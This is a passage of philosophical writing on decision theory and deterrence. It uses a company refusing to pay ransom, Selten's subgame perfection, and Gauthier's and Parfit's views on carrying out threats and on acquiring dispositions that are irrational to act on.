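The comparison makes the policy easier to understand, because many people admire a company that refuses to pay extortionists. But they may admire it partly because refusing discourages other criminals, and the last person in the universe has nobody to discourage. If there were no future attacks to deter, a company that refused to pay after being attacked would be giving up $10 million of data to save $1 million.

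The decision theorist says that once a predictor responds to what an agent would do in a situation that may never occur, the agent is playing a game, and a good strategy for a game can do badly in one branch. But since Reinhard Selten's work in the 1960s, game theorists have usually required a good strategy to be optimal in every subgame too. If the attack on the company begins a new subgame, a company that cares only about this attack will pay. Its threat to refuse therefore isn't credible, and a criminal who knows this will attack.

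Gauthier's later view gives the same verdict for a different reason. Refusing to pay is a policy of deterrence, like a threat, and he held that carrying out a failed threat is irrational. One commenter under MacAskill's essay drew the opposite lesson from nuclear deterrence, arguing that a state that always chooses the best response to its present situation would never strike back after a nuclear attack, and so could not deter one. Parfit reports that Gauthier had himself argued that a state couldn't intend to retaliate if it believed retaliating would be irrational. Parfit answers that people can sometimes acquire a disposition even though they think acting on it would be irrational, as the man with the drug does. He adds that even if deterrence required a state to believe that retaliating is rational, the usefulness of that belief would not make it true.
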